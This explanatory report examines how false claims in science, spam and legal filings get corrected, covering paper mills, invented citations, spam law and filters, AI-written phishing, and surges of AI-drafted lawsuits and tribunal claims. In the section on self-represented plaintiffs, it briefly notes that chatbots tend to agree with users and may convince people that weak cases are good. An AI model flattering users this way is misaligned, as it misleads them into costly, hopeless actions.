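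The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* had published a notice for 38.2% of its troublesome papers, compared with 13% at *Oncotarget*. Journals took an average of 541 days after the comment to retract a paper. Because editors hadn't finished with many recent cases, the researchers estimated that the share with a notice would eventually reach 34% for papers published in 2019.

PubPeer doesn't check whether a complaint is right, so some of these papers may have needed no correction. Most of the papers in the sample also didn't come from mills. About 64% of the comments concerned manipulated data or images, and nearly four-fifths of the troublesome papers were in journals in the top quarter by impact. Real laboratories often manipulate images after running an experiment, to make the result look better.

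Publishers are similarly slow to resolve complaints about clinical research. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, a 2025 study, followed almost 900 papers that researchers had reported to publishers. Publishers decided only 13% of the cases within a year, and fewer than a third over a median of more than three years. About 85% of the decisions were retractions or expressions of concern, so most complaints that received an answer were sound.

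Journals act much more often after an official investigation. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós cite earlier studies in which 73% and 83% of papers with confirmed misconduct received a notice. But the author's own university usually does the investigating, and it has an interest in finding nothing.

Richardson describes editors telling sleuths that they will consider each reported paper only on its own merits. This policy protects a mill whose papers look harmless individually, and it resembles AdRev's offer to fix MediaMuv's false claims one song at a time. Publishers don't always follow it, since most retractions in 2023 came in batches of more than ten.

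### Tortured phrases

Strange wording is one of the sleuths' most useful clues. A paper may use "flag to clamor" where an engineer would write "signal to noise" (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, 2024). Other examples are "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "bosom peril" for breast cancer. Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov drew attention to the problem in *Tortured phrases* (2021).

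Tortured phrases come from mills that copy existing papers. To get past plagiarism checks, a mill runs the copied text through software that replaces words with synonyms without distinguishing technical terms from ordinary words. Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener searches the literature for known tortured phrases, and a person then checks each result, because a paper may contain the phrases for an innocent reason. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) quotes so many of them that its author expected the Screener to flag it.

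The rewording kept the original authors from noticing the copying, but the phrases let strangers object on their behalf. Richardson and colleagues also used the phrases to find suspicious conferences. They identified at least seven series run by the engineering society IEEE in which every meeting had an unusual number of papers containing such phrases.

Large language models remove this clue. They learn from technical writing in which "signal to noise" is a fixed term, so they normally leave it unchanged when they reword a passage. *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2022) describes an experiment in which people could spot rewording by older tools, but were right only 53% of the time with the largest models, little better than chance. A mill can also use a language model to write a paper without copying an existing one.

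Better detectors can't recover the clue, because fluent text contains no tortured phrases. Martel and colleagues built software that found 87% of the tortured phrases in a test, but about four in ten of its flags were wrong, so experts would have to check them. The software can still help clean up papers from before the change.

### Formulaic papers from public data

A mill can also avoid inventing data by using public health surveys such as NHANES. Suppose a survey records 50 exposures and 20 illnesses, giving 1,000 pairs that a formulaic paper could link. Even if no exposure affected any illness, about 50 pairs would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. Each of those could become a paper with real data and correct arithmetic.

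In a 2025 *PLOS Biology* paper, Tulsi Suchak, Matt Spick and colleagues identified 341 NHANES papers of this type. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. When the researchers applied a standard correction for multiple comparisons to 28 papers on depression, only 13 of the reported links remained significant.

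Some of these papers are near-copies of earlier ones, but most don't take anything from another author. They also contain no duplicated images or impossible numbers for a sleuth to find. Often the false claim is only implied. Readers are led to believe that the researchers set out to test this link, when they or their software may have tried hundreds. Only someone who knew about the discarded tests could prove that false.

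Spick and colleagues' forecasts for other health datasets allowed for long-term trends, seasonal changes and random variation, according to the GRADE Working Group. Ordinary growth is therefore unlikely to explain the excess papers the researchers found, but the method can't show whether a mill, an AI system or an ambitious student wrote any one of them.

### Invented references

Language models sometimes produce references to papers that don't exist. Anyone can check such a reference in a minute or two by searching for the title, so it should be among the easiest false claims to correct.

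Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the medical archive PubMed Central. They looked up each title in large catalogues and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail this search because of typing errors or gaps in the catalogues. The share of failures was stable until late 2022, so the researchers used that level as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. They estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued.

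Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues counted far fewer in an audit for *The Lancet*, finding 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

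Both audits covered PubMed Central and found a steep rise in invented references, but Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in three years. Topaz's count is probably lower mainly because the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, a limitation noted in Practical Neurology (2026). Invented papers usually have no identifier. Topaz's team also measured how often its flags were right (91%) but not how many invented references it missed, so its count is better read as a minimum. Zhao's estimate depends on the normal failure rate having stayed the same.

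Smaller studies support this. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number at a conference on computing education rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Software had flagged 464 references as suspicious across several conferences and journals, but that study's researchers confirmed only 30 by hand, so an editor who trusted the software alone would have accused many honest authors.

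### Scholars credited with work they never did

An invented reference may name a real scholar, who then has some reason to object. Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh found repeated citations of a "phantom article" under his name, according to the university's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026). The article, "Education Governance and Datafication", also listed Nelli Piattoeva as an author. It kept reappearing because language models combine real authors, journals and keywords in predictable ways, as Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* explains.

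Williamson noticed and complained publicly, but most scholars have little reason to do the same, because an invented reference takes none of their work and gives them credit. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* rules out plagiarism for this reason. A scholar may not mind an extra citation, just as Prendergast's students never protest when an assistant marks them too high. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were less likely than real ones to name anyone with a publication record. When they did name a real scholar, that scholar had on average 68.8% more publications than those in comparable real references. Scholars with that many publications are less likely to notice one more citation among thousands.

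A scholar who objects has to write to each journal separately. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers his team had identified were still uncorrected. Journals may have needed more time, but the check is simple.

Checks before publication miss most invented references too. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of them pass arXiv's moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with references they couldn't match, and 85.3% of those references remained in the published journal versions. Some editors may not check their own references. Retraction Watch (2026) reported that at least nine of the 31 references in an editorial by the editors of a higher education journal cited articles that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors.

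### What AI has changed

Paper mills are older than chatbots. The earliest suspected mill paper that a journal has retracted dates from 2004, according to GIJN. Richardson and colleagues measured the 1.5-year doubling mostly on papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so chatbots can't explain it. Demand for publications explains it better. In a 2022–2023 survey that Richardson and colleagues cite, 46.7% of medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China said they had bought or sold papers, let others write theirs, or written papers for others.

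The evidence that AI caused a change is strongest for invented references. Before late 2022 they were too rare to distinguish from ordinary errors, and they increased steeply after people began using chatbots to find sources. Zhao and colleagues also found more of them in fields and papers with more signs of AI writing. The Lancet audit couldn't determine the cause of any particular reference, and Topaz's team mentions mills and deliberate misconduct as other possibilities. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, which fits careless use of a chatbot better than it fits a mill.

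The evidence that AI caused the growth in formulaic papers is weaker. The jump from four a year to 33 came in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was available, so something else started the growth. AI may well have accelerated it afterwards, because software can now run the analysis and write the text in hours.

There is no good count of invented experiments, but Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, a letter responding to Richardson and colleagues, argues that AI is pushing the cost of producing a fraudulent paper towards zero while peer review remains expensive. But a mill sells more than writing. A customer of a broker like ARDA also pays for guaranteed publication, which a chatbot can't provide.

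If mills do switch to language models, the usual statistics may not show it. Experts compiled the set of suspect papers largely by looking for repeated content, and a model can write each paper from scratch. Sleuths could therefore identify fewer papers while the mills produce more, just as complaints to the photograph register fell when cheats stopped copying.

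## Spam

Unlike readers of an invented medical paper, who seldom learn that it misled them, people who receive spam usually recognise it at once. Almost none of them sue, because each message takes only a few seconds of their time. Spam is a long-running example of diffuse harm that people notice.

In 1978 Gary Thurek advertised his employer's computers to about 600 users of ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and other users complained almost immediately, according to *Silence of the Spam* (Rutenberg, 2011). By 2011 roughly three-quarters of all email was spam. Some spam is truthful advertising that nobody asked for. Much of the rest contains false claims about who sent it, what is for sale or, in phishing, why the recipient should type in a password.

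### What spam earns and what it costs

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how often spam leads to a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a network of home computers that criminals had secretly taken over and used to send spam. Storm's operators sent instructions to the infected machines through relay computers. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the spam that passed through, so anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy showed an error message at checkout, and the researchers counted each attempt to pay as a sale.

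| Over 26 days | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | |
| Messages that reached a mail server | about 82.7 million | 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. A spammer on a 50% commission would earn $3.93 per million, while hiring someone to send a million messages cost a little under $80. Anyone who paid for delivery would therefore have lost money on pharmacy spam, and the researchers suspected that Storm's operators were sending it for themselves. They estimated that the whole network might take in about $3.5 million a year. They warned others not to apply their rates to other campaigns, because they had data on only 28 sales.

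Postal junk mail cost at least $250,000 per million letters, and about 2% of recipients responded. Postage forced advertisers to choose their targets. Email removed that limit, so a spammer could profit from a product that almost nobody wanted.

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is a loss of about $100 for every dollar earned. Their working paper (Reiley and Rao 2012) put this ratio at three times that of car theft.

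The $20 billion works out to a little over $60 a year for each American. That is cautious compared with other estimates. Rutenberg cites one of $71 billion from a research firm that also estimated that people take 16 seconds to identify a spam message, which seems long for obvious spam. Even at 16 seconds, someone who earns $30 an hour loses 13 cents per message, too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

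### The CAN-SPAM Act

The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets companies send advertising email without permission, but they must not forge the sender's details or use a deceptive subject line. They must also give a postal address and stop emailing anyone who opts out.

The FTC enforces most of the Act. States can claim up to $250 for each unlawful message their residents receive, according to the U.S. Code (2011), and internet and email providers can claim up to $100. Recipients can't sue under the Act. A general private right to sue was a "non-starter" in the Congress that passed the Act, according to *Just who is an Internet access service provider under CAN-SPAM?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. The Act also overrode most state spam laws, except those against falsehood and deception.

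Rutenberg argues that everyone with standing to sue spammers lacks either the money or the incentive to do so. A provider that puts a spammer out of business also helps its competitors, much as a company that defeats a bad patent helps its whole industry. *§ 9.05 CAN-SPAM Act* also requires providers to show that spam has adversely affected them. James Gordon, who ran a small email service in Washington State, deliberately collected spam and sued the senders. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that he had no standing because he had not suffered the kind of harm the Act covers.

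Large providers won some enormous judgments. In 2009 a court ordered the spammer Sanford Wallace to pay Facebook $711 million, but he was already seeking bankruptcy protection and Facebook did not expect to collect most of it. He later pleaded guilty in a criminal case over spam on Facebook and served time in prison.

*An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2010) found that the Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam sent or received, or on the amount that came from the United States. At most 7% of spam complied with the Act in its first year, and under 1% did in 2006, according to figures from the filtering company MX Logic in InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*.

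A later study, *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015), compared 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 with monthly news reports of prosecutions, fines and detentions. Detentions seemed to deter spammers but fines did not, and Kigerl suggests that many spammers earn enough to pay them. Spam volume changes from month to month for many other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than a clear fall after the law took effect would have been.

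### Suing over unwanted calls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 lets recipients sue, which CAN-SPAM does not. It bans many automated and recorded calls to people who haven't agreed to them, and courts also apply it to text messages. Anyone who receives an unlawful call can claim $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law deliberately, without proving a financial loss. A separate provision lets people on the national Do Not Call Registry claim up to $500 a call from telemarketers who phone them repeatedly.

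Fixed damages can make a tiny harm worth suing over, especially if a lawyer combines thousands of claims. Thomas Krakauer sued the television company Dish Network over calls that one of its dealers made to people on the registry. In 2017 a jury awarded $400 for each of about 51,000 calls, and the judge tripled the total to $61 million. Americans filed more than 4,000 lawsuits under the Act in 2016, up from a few hundred at the start of the decade.

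Businesses complain that the Act also rewards opportunists. Melody Stoops of Pennsylvania bought at least 35 mobile phones and chose Florida numbers because she expected debt collectors to call them looking for previous owners who had fallen behind on their loans. She testified that suing callers was her business. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that she lacked standing because she had wanted the calls.

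Even sincere claimants sue companies they can find. A bank that calls a customer's old number is easy to identify and can pay damages, unlike a criminal who forges his number and works abroad. Much the same has happened with email in Washington State, where recipients can claim $500 for a message with a misleading subject line. After the state's supreme court read that law broadly in April 2025, lawyers sued several well-known retailers over subject lines that made claims such as when a sale would end.

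The right to sue produced far more enforcement than CAN-SPAM did, but calls did not visibly fall. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 30 billion automated calls in 2017 and 53 billion in 2024, including lawful ones such as appointment reminders. The total might have been higher without the Act, because internet telephony had made calling very cheap. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that the Act also covers AI voices, but to sue, a recipient still has to find out who made the call.

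### How filters use complaints

Filters have done far more than lawsuits to keep spam out of inboxes. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised a method that learns from messages people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. For each word, the filter calculates how much more often it appears in spam, then combines the results using Bayes' rule:

odds of spam = starting odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

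Suppose half of a user's mail is spam, so the starting odds that a message is spam are 1 to 1. A new message contains "pills", which is 40 times as common in spam as in other mail, "unsubscribe", which is 4 times as common, and a colleague's name, which is one-twentieth as common. The odds become 1 × 40 × 4 × 1/20, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. A filter that diverts only messages above 99% would deliver this one. Modern filters use more complex models and many other signals, but they still need sorted examples to learn from.

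Users supply these examples when they click "report spam". The click gives the filter evidence but doesn't start a dispute. The user doesn't need standing, proof, or a loss large enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The sender gets no hearing, and nobody rules on whether the message was unlawful. Because the provider combines the clicks of millions of people, a mistaken report makes little difference, and a correct one helps protect people who haven't seen the message yet. Spammers have tried to corrupt the evidence by marking their own messages as "not spam" from accounts they control.

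Providers also judge senders by their past behaviour. Many use blocklists of computers that have sent mail to spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to catch spammers. When Kanich and colleagues checked one such list, it included 81% of the Storm machines that had reported on their deliveries. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any instructions, and half of the others were listed within an hour and a half. Blocklists don't depend on complaints, but they protect only people whose providers use them, and the researchers found many small domains that seemed to have no effective defence.

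Tracking senders' reputations does little good if a spammer can pretend to be someone else, and email originally let senders write any address in the "from" line. Three standards now make forgery harder. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. DMARC lets the owner ask other providers to reject messages that fail these checks. Authentication helps providers attach complaints to the right sender, but it doesn't show that a message is honest, because a spammer can register a new domain and sign mail correctly.

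Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends its users more than 5,000 messages a day to authenticate those messages and offer an easy way to unsubscribe. Senders must also keep the share of their messages reported as spam below 0.3%. In effect, Google uses complaint rates to decide whose mail gets through, whereas a court would examine one message at a time.

### What filtering costs

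Filters also misclassify legitimate mail. In 2015 Google said that Gmail wrongly sent less than 0.05% of wanted mail to the spam folder. For a provider that handles a billion legitimate messages a day, that could mean up to 500,000 mistakes a day. An applicant whose job offer goes to spam may never know, and the employer may assume that she wasn't interested.

The sender is then a wronged party with nowhere to object. The Act's text on govinfo, the US government's publications site, leaves providers free to refuse mail under their own policies. In 2022 the Republican National Committee sued Google, claiming that Gmail diverted its fundraising emails to spam. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 and an amended version the next year. A small business with the same problem would have even less chance of a hearing.

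Filtering favours large providers because they see more mail and receive more reports. Reiley and Rao concluded that these economies of scale had helped concentrate email in a few companies. According to an early FTC report to Congress on the Act, nine providers already controlled over 60% of the market for consumer email accounts. People who run their own mail servers must follow the rules of companies like Google and Microsoft, or their messages won't reach most of their recipients.

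### Spam and phishing written by AI

*AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that AI was writing at least 51% of spam by April 2025. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks ran three AI-text detectors on malicious emails. They calibrated the detectors on messages from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. The share was about 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. The sample contained only messages that Barracuda had caught, so it can't show how much AI-written spam got past filters.

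Spammers mostly used AI to correct their English and produce several versions of a message. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, was not worried as long as AI spam remained text. Spammers were already varying their wording in 2008, when the Storm botnet filled templates with random words to make every message different.

AI changes spam more when it personalises messages. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested 7,700 participants with phishing emails that software had tailored using information from web searches. These participants clicked almost three times as often as people who received generic phishing, whether a person or a model had written the generic version. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) found that 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated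 emails, the same share as for emails by human experts. It estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

Personalised phishing also makes pooled complaints less effective. If a million people receive much the same message, a few hundred reports can protect the rest. If each receives a different message, a report on the wording helps nobody else, and the filter has to rely on what the messages share, such as the servers that send them or the websites they link to.

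*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) reports that filters based on fixed rules and keywords do much worse on mail that a language model has rephrased. Criminals now sell software that tests phishing emails against filters and rewrites any that are blocked, according to Udinmwen's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (2026).

Language models can also help defenders. In the study of automated phishing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and never flagged a legitimate one. That sample is too small to show that the model is safe as a filter. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, the result would only show with 95% confidence that the model wrongly flags less than about 0.8% of legitimate emails, which is 16 times the ceiling Google reported for Gmail. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* found that newer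 models recognised phishing well but struggled to separate spam from mail that people want. That distinction depends on what each recipient wants, so filters will probably still need users' reports.

No public figures track how much spam reaches inboxes over time, so it isn't clear how effective filters have remained. *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026) reports that Gmail blocks 100 million phishing attempts a day. Google gave the same figure in 2020, and it excludes attempts that get through. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* says that AI has made phishing more effective and widespread, but that the usual defences still help a great deal.

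In June 2026 Google sued a suspected Chinese operation called Outsider Enterprise over scam texts, some of them sent in Google's name. *Шахраї використовували штучний інтелект Gemini для створення спам-повідомлень* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Google accused the group of sending Android users 2.5 million messages in two weeks, and its members of encouraging one another to use Google's own chatbot, Gemini, to write code for fake websites. Google also worked with three phone companies to block the texts. The recipients were the intended victims, but Google had the evidence and money to sue, and a reputation to protect.

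## Floods of automated and AI-written complaints

Unlike a spam report, a lawsuit or formal complaint takes hours to write, and a chatbot can now do most of that writing. If this leads wronged parties who used to give up to complain, AI could raise the share of false claims that get corrected, though it could also lower it. Courts, tribunals and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints about public bodies, usually for free) offer the best evidence so far, because they count the cases they receive. They mostly hear challenges to decisions, but many of those decisions rest on claims that stand unless someone contests them, such as an employer's stated reason for sacking a worker or an official's finding that an applicant is too healthy for a disability benefit.

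### Suing without a lawyer

In *The New Pro Se*, Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, leaving out prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, people without lawyers filed 11.33% of the cases. Afterwards they filed 16.94%, and 22.30% in the last quarter of the data.

The number of these cases also rose, from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while cases filed by lawyers fell by 3%. Total civil filings grew by only 2.9%, so the mix of cases changed more than the number.

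After ChatGPT came out, the share began to climb by about 3 percentage points a year, up from less than 0.1, with no immediate jump. One would expect this pattern if people took up a new tool gradually. The increase remained after adjustments for court district, type of case and the pandemic. Something else that changed after 2022 could still have caused it, and the paper makes no causal claim. The share rose from 28.16% to 35.60% in civil rights cases, but it barely moved in intellectual property and fell in immigration. People can ask a chatbot about an immigration case as easily as about a civil rights one, so access to the tool can't be the whole explanation.

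Cohen-Sasson had no record of who had used AI, so the study looked for signs of it in the text of 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers. It ranked each complaint on three measures: how much its sentence length varies (AI text tends to be more even), how often it uses words that AI favours, and how varied its vocabulary is. It flagged a complaint as showing signs of AI use if its average rank on the three was above the 75th percentile.

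Some people have always written like that, so the method also flags complaints from before ChatGPT. The share it flagged rose above that earlier level by 13.9 percentage points for complaints that people wrote freely, and by 4.3 points for those on a court's standard form, which leaves less room for a chatbot's prose.

A flag like this can show that a large group of documents has changed, but not that AI wrote any one of them. Among the freely written complaints whose cases had ended, 406 of 2,317 (17.5%) carried the flag. If AI accounts for the whole increase of 13.9 points, roughly a fifth of the flagged complaints came from people who write that way without AI. The flag also misses anyone who asked a chatbot whether to sue and then wrote the complaint themselves.

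The paper checks its flag by comparing the share of flagged complaints with ChatGPT's weekly users. The two rose almost exactly in step (a correlation of 0.94), but this is a weak check because any two things that grow steadily over the same three years will correlate. A better check is that the three traits increasingly appeared in the same complaint. Before ChatGPT, 2.08% of freely written complaints had all three, compared with 8.31% afterwards.

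### Why the flagged complaints did worse

Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Cases with flagged complaints were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8% against 39.0%). The flagged complaints did worse even though they contained more legal citations, about 6 per 1,000 words against 4.4.

Timing may explain part of the gap. The data stop in 2025, so a complaint from that year counts only if its case ended within months, and cases that end that quickly have often been dismissed. Flagged complaints are more common in the later years. The paper acknowledges that many recent cases were still open, so longer follow-up may shrink the gap.

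If the gap is real, it could have several causes. Federal judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot can supply citations more easily than facts about what happened to the plaintiff. People may also file weaker cases when filing takes less effort. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a person with a weak case may come to believe it is a good one. The study's design can't separate these explanations.

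Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the others. Only 47 of these cases were flagged, so the first figure represents three wins, which is too few to support a conclusion. Both rates leave out settlements, although a settlement is the best realistic result for many plaintiffs.

About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people new to the sample, compared with 70% of other complaints. That counts against the idea that a few habitual litigants were using AI to file more. The surge did not come mainly from very poor people either, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs who received a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

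### The flooding dataset

Officials outside the courts also blame AI for extra work. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects examples from around the world. It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. Agents here include ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search. The definition covers longer requests as well as more numerous ones, since a court can receive the same number of lawsuits as last year and still need twice as long to read them.

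The researchers used a language model to list 2,288 services that might be affected, across 12 countries and 13 areas such as benefits, tax and justice. Further rounds of automated searching and review, with a person checking at the start and the end, reduced these to 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement by an official or a reputable outside source that AI was responsible. Officials had attributed the change to AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources had done so in the other 26.

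In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. Dutch homeowners objected to official valuations of their property. Not all of the extra requests were honest, as in Brazil, where people submitted AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits.

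These data can't show that AI caused the surges, because a case qualified only if someone had already said it did. Schmitz and colleagues say the collection supports no claim about cause or about how common flooding is. They looked only for positive cases, 59 of the 84 cases have no series of yearly figures, and some of the existing series start rising before ChatGPT's release. They argue that so many officials in different countries are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. But the officials may not be independent, since they read the same news, and an agency short of staff has a reason to prefer an explanation outside its control. The collection probably also misses cases, because nobody can spot AI in a form made of tick boxes.

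There is better evidence that people complain more when complaining is easier, whatever the tool. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study which found that reports of problems to the city of Boston rose by 33% after it introduced a reporting app. They expect floods of requests to be worst where a successful request is worth money and the difficulty of filing used to limit numbers, as with lawsuits and tax refunds.

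### British employment tribunals

Employment tribunals in Great Britain fit that description. Workers pay nothing to bring claims for unfair dismissal or unpaid wages, and tribunals rarely make the loser pay the other side's costs. In the year to March 2026, tribunals received 50,000 single claims (those not part of a group) and completed 26,000, leaving 64,000 open, according to Workplace Journal's *Employment tribunal caseload hits record high in 2025/26* (2026). In the next quarter they received 14,000 and completed 6,100, leaving a record 70,000 open, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The ministry warns that the 70,000 figure may be about 3% too high.

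EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that new employment tribunal claims rose by 39% over the year to March, while completed ones fell by 12%. Working backwards gives about 36,000 claims received and 29,500 completed the year before, so the backlog would have grown by about 6,500 even if nothing had changed. The extra claims added about 14,000 to it, and the drop in completed cases about 3,500. Even if AI explained every additional claim, it would account for a little under 60% of the backlog's growth, plus any part of the slowdown caused by longer and messier paperwork.

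Nobody has established that AI explains the rise in employment tribunal claims. At a meeting in March 2026, Barry Clarke, the president of the employment tribunals in England and Wales, said that judges saw AI as a possible factor in more complex claims, but he called this view anecdotal and saw no obvious reason for the rise in numbers. Levitt, a justice minister, said in a written answer to Parliament (*Employment Tribunals Service*, 2026) that the government had not formally assessed AI's effect on the caseload.

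Lawyers also disagree about how much AI is to blame. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* quotes one who sees AI producing claims of hundreds of pages that include every possible complaint, however weak. Another says that tribunal delays predate chatbots and come from years of underfunding.

Workers normally have to notify Acas, a public body that tries to settle workplace disputes, before they can go to a tribunal. Monthly cases at Acas rose too, by 40% between July 2023 and September 2025, according to its *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales*. Notifying Acas takes little more than names and contact details, so help with drafting can't explain much of the increase. Chatbots might still have led people to think they had a case, or there may have been more disputes.

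### Emergency applications

The evidence against AI is strongest for interim relief applications. A worker who says she lost her job for whistleblowing can ask for interim relief, an emergency order that makes the employer take her back or keep paying her until the full hearing. She must apply within seven days of the dismissal and show that she has a "pretty good chance" of winning. The courts treat this as a stricter test than being more likely than not to win, and most applicants fail.

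Tribunals across Great Britain used to receive perhaps 20 of these applications a year. Most offices now receive about 20 a month, often with signs of AI use, according to Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026), guidance by Clarke and the Scottish president, Susan Walker. That is 240 a year per office, 12 times the old national total, so nine such offices would be enough to produce the hundredfold rise that Scottish Legal News reports. The timing and size of this rise are hard to explain without AI. Few people who have just lost their job could write a legal application in a week unaided, but a chatbot can write one in minutes.

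The law requires tribunals to hear these applications as soon as practicable, so they postpone other people's hearings to make room. The presidents now allow three hours for each: one for the judge to read, half an hour for each side to speak, and one for the decision. Twenty applications a month take 60 hours of a judge's time in each office, nearly all of it spent on requests that fail. Clarke and Walker say that AI often produces submissions that are too long and miss the key points, though they don't object to AI as such. In their experience, strong cases are usually easy to identify and explain.

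### Benefit appeals and judicial review

A rise in appeals against benefit decisions looks more like wronged people objecting. The table compares it with other British figures. The tribunal rows cover April to June 2026, and the last row covers the year to March 2026.

| | New cases | Change on a year earlier | Change in cases completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment tribunals, single claims | 14,000 | +28% | −6% |
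| Benefit appeals | 46,000 | +55% | +9% |
| Immigration and asylum appeals | 22,000 | −21% | +30% |
| Public Services Ombudsman for Wales | 4,183 | +29% | +29% |

Claimants won 60% of the benefit appeals that judges decided at a hearing, the same as a year before. Those were mostly appeals from before the surge, so the figure can't yet show whether chatbots are encouraging hopeless appeals, which might lower the success rate. The appeals that the tribunal completed in this quarter were on average 37 weeks old, so people had sent in a typical one around the end of August 2025, and the number of new appeals stayed fairly steady until that autumn. The first good evidence about the newer appeals will come in the results for 2027.

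Appeals also rose at very different rates depending on the benefit, from 48% for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, to 187% for Disability Living Allowance. Immigration appeals fell. Changes in how many claims officials refuse, and why, probably matter at least as much as chatbots.

Judges have also begun to suspect the use of AI in judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports 2,630 applications in England and Wales in the first half of 2026. At that rate the year's total would be 5,260, which is 44% more than the 3,647 in 2025. The paper gives the increase as 36% because it divides the difference by the average of the two years. In June, the judge in charge of the court that hears these cases told a meeting that he suspected people without lawyers were using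 AI to file claims.

Guy and Tomlinson are cautious about this. Judicial review caseloads have always gone up and down for many reasons, and non-immigration cases regularly passed 2,000 a year in the 1990s and 2000s. They also expect AI to affect judicial review less than ordinary complaints procedures, which cost little or nothing to enter, so they say it would be striking if AI had changed even judicial review.

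### Ombudsmen and regulators

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* reports 27,625 complaints in 2025–26, up 33% and covering every type of council service. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints about property firms and landlords to The Property Ombudsman, an independent scheme, rose by more than half between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. It lists AI tools as one cause, along with greater awareness of consumers' rights and new housing laws.

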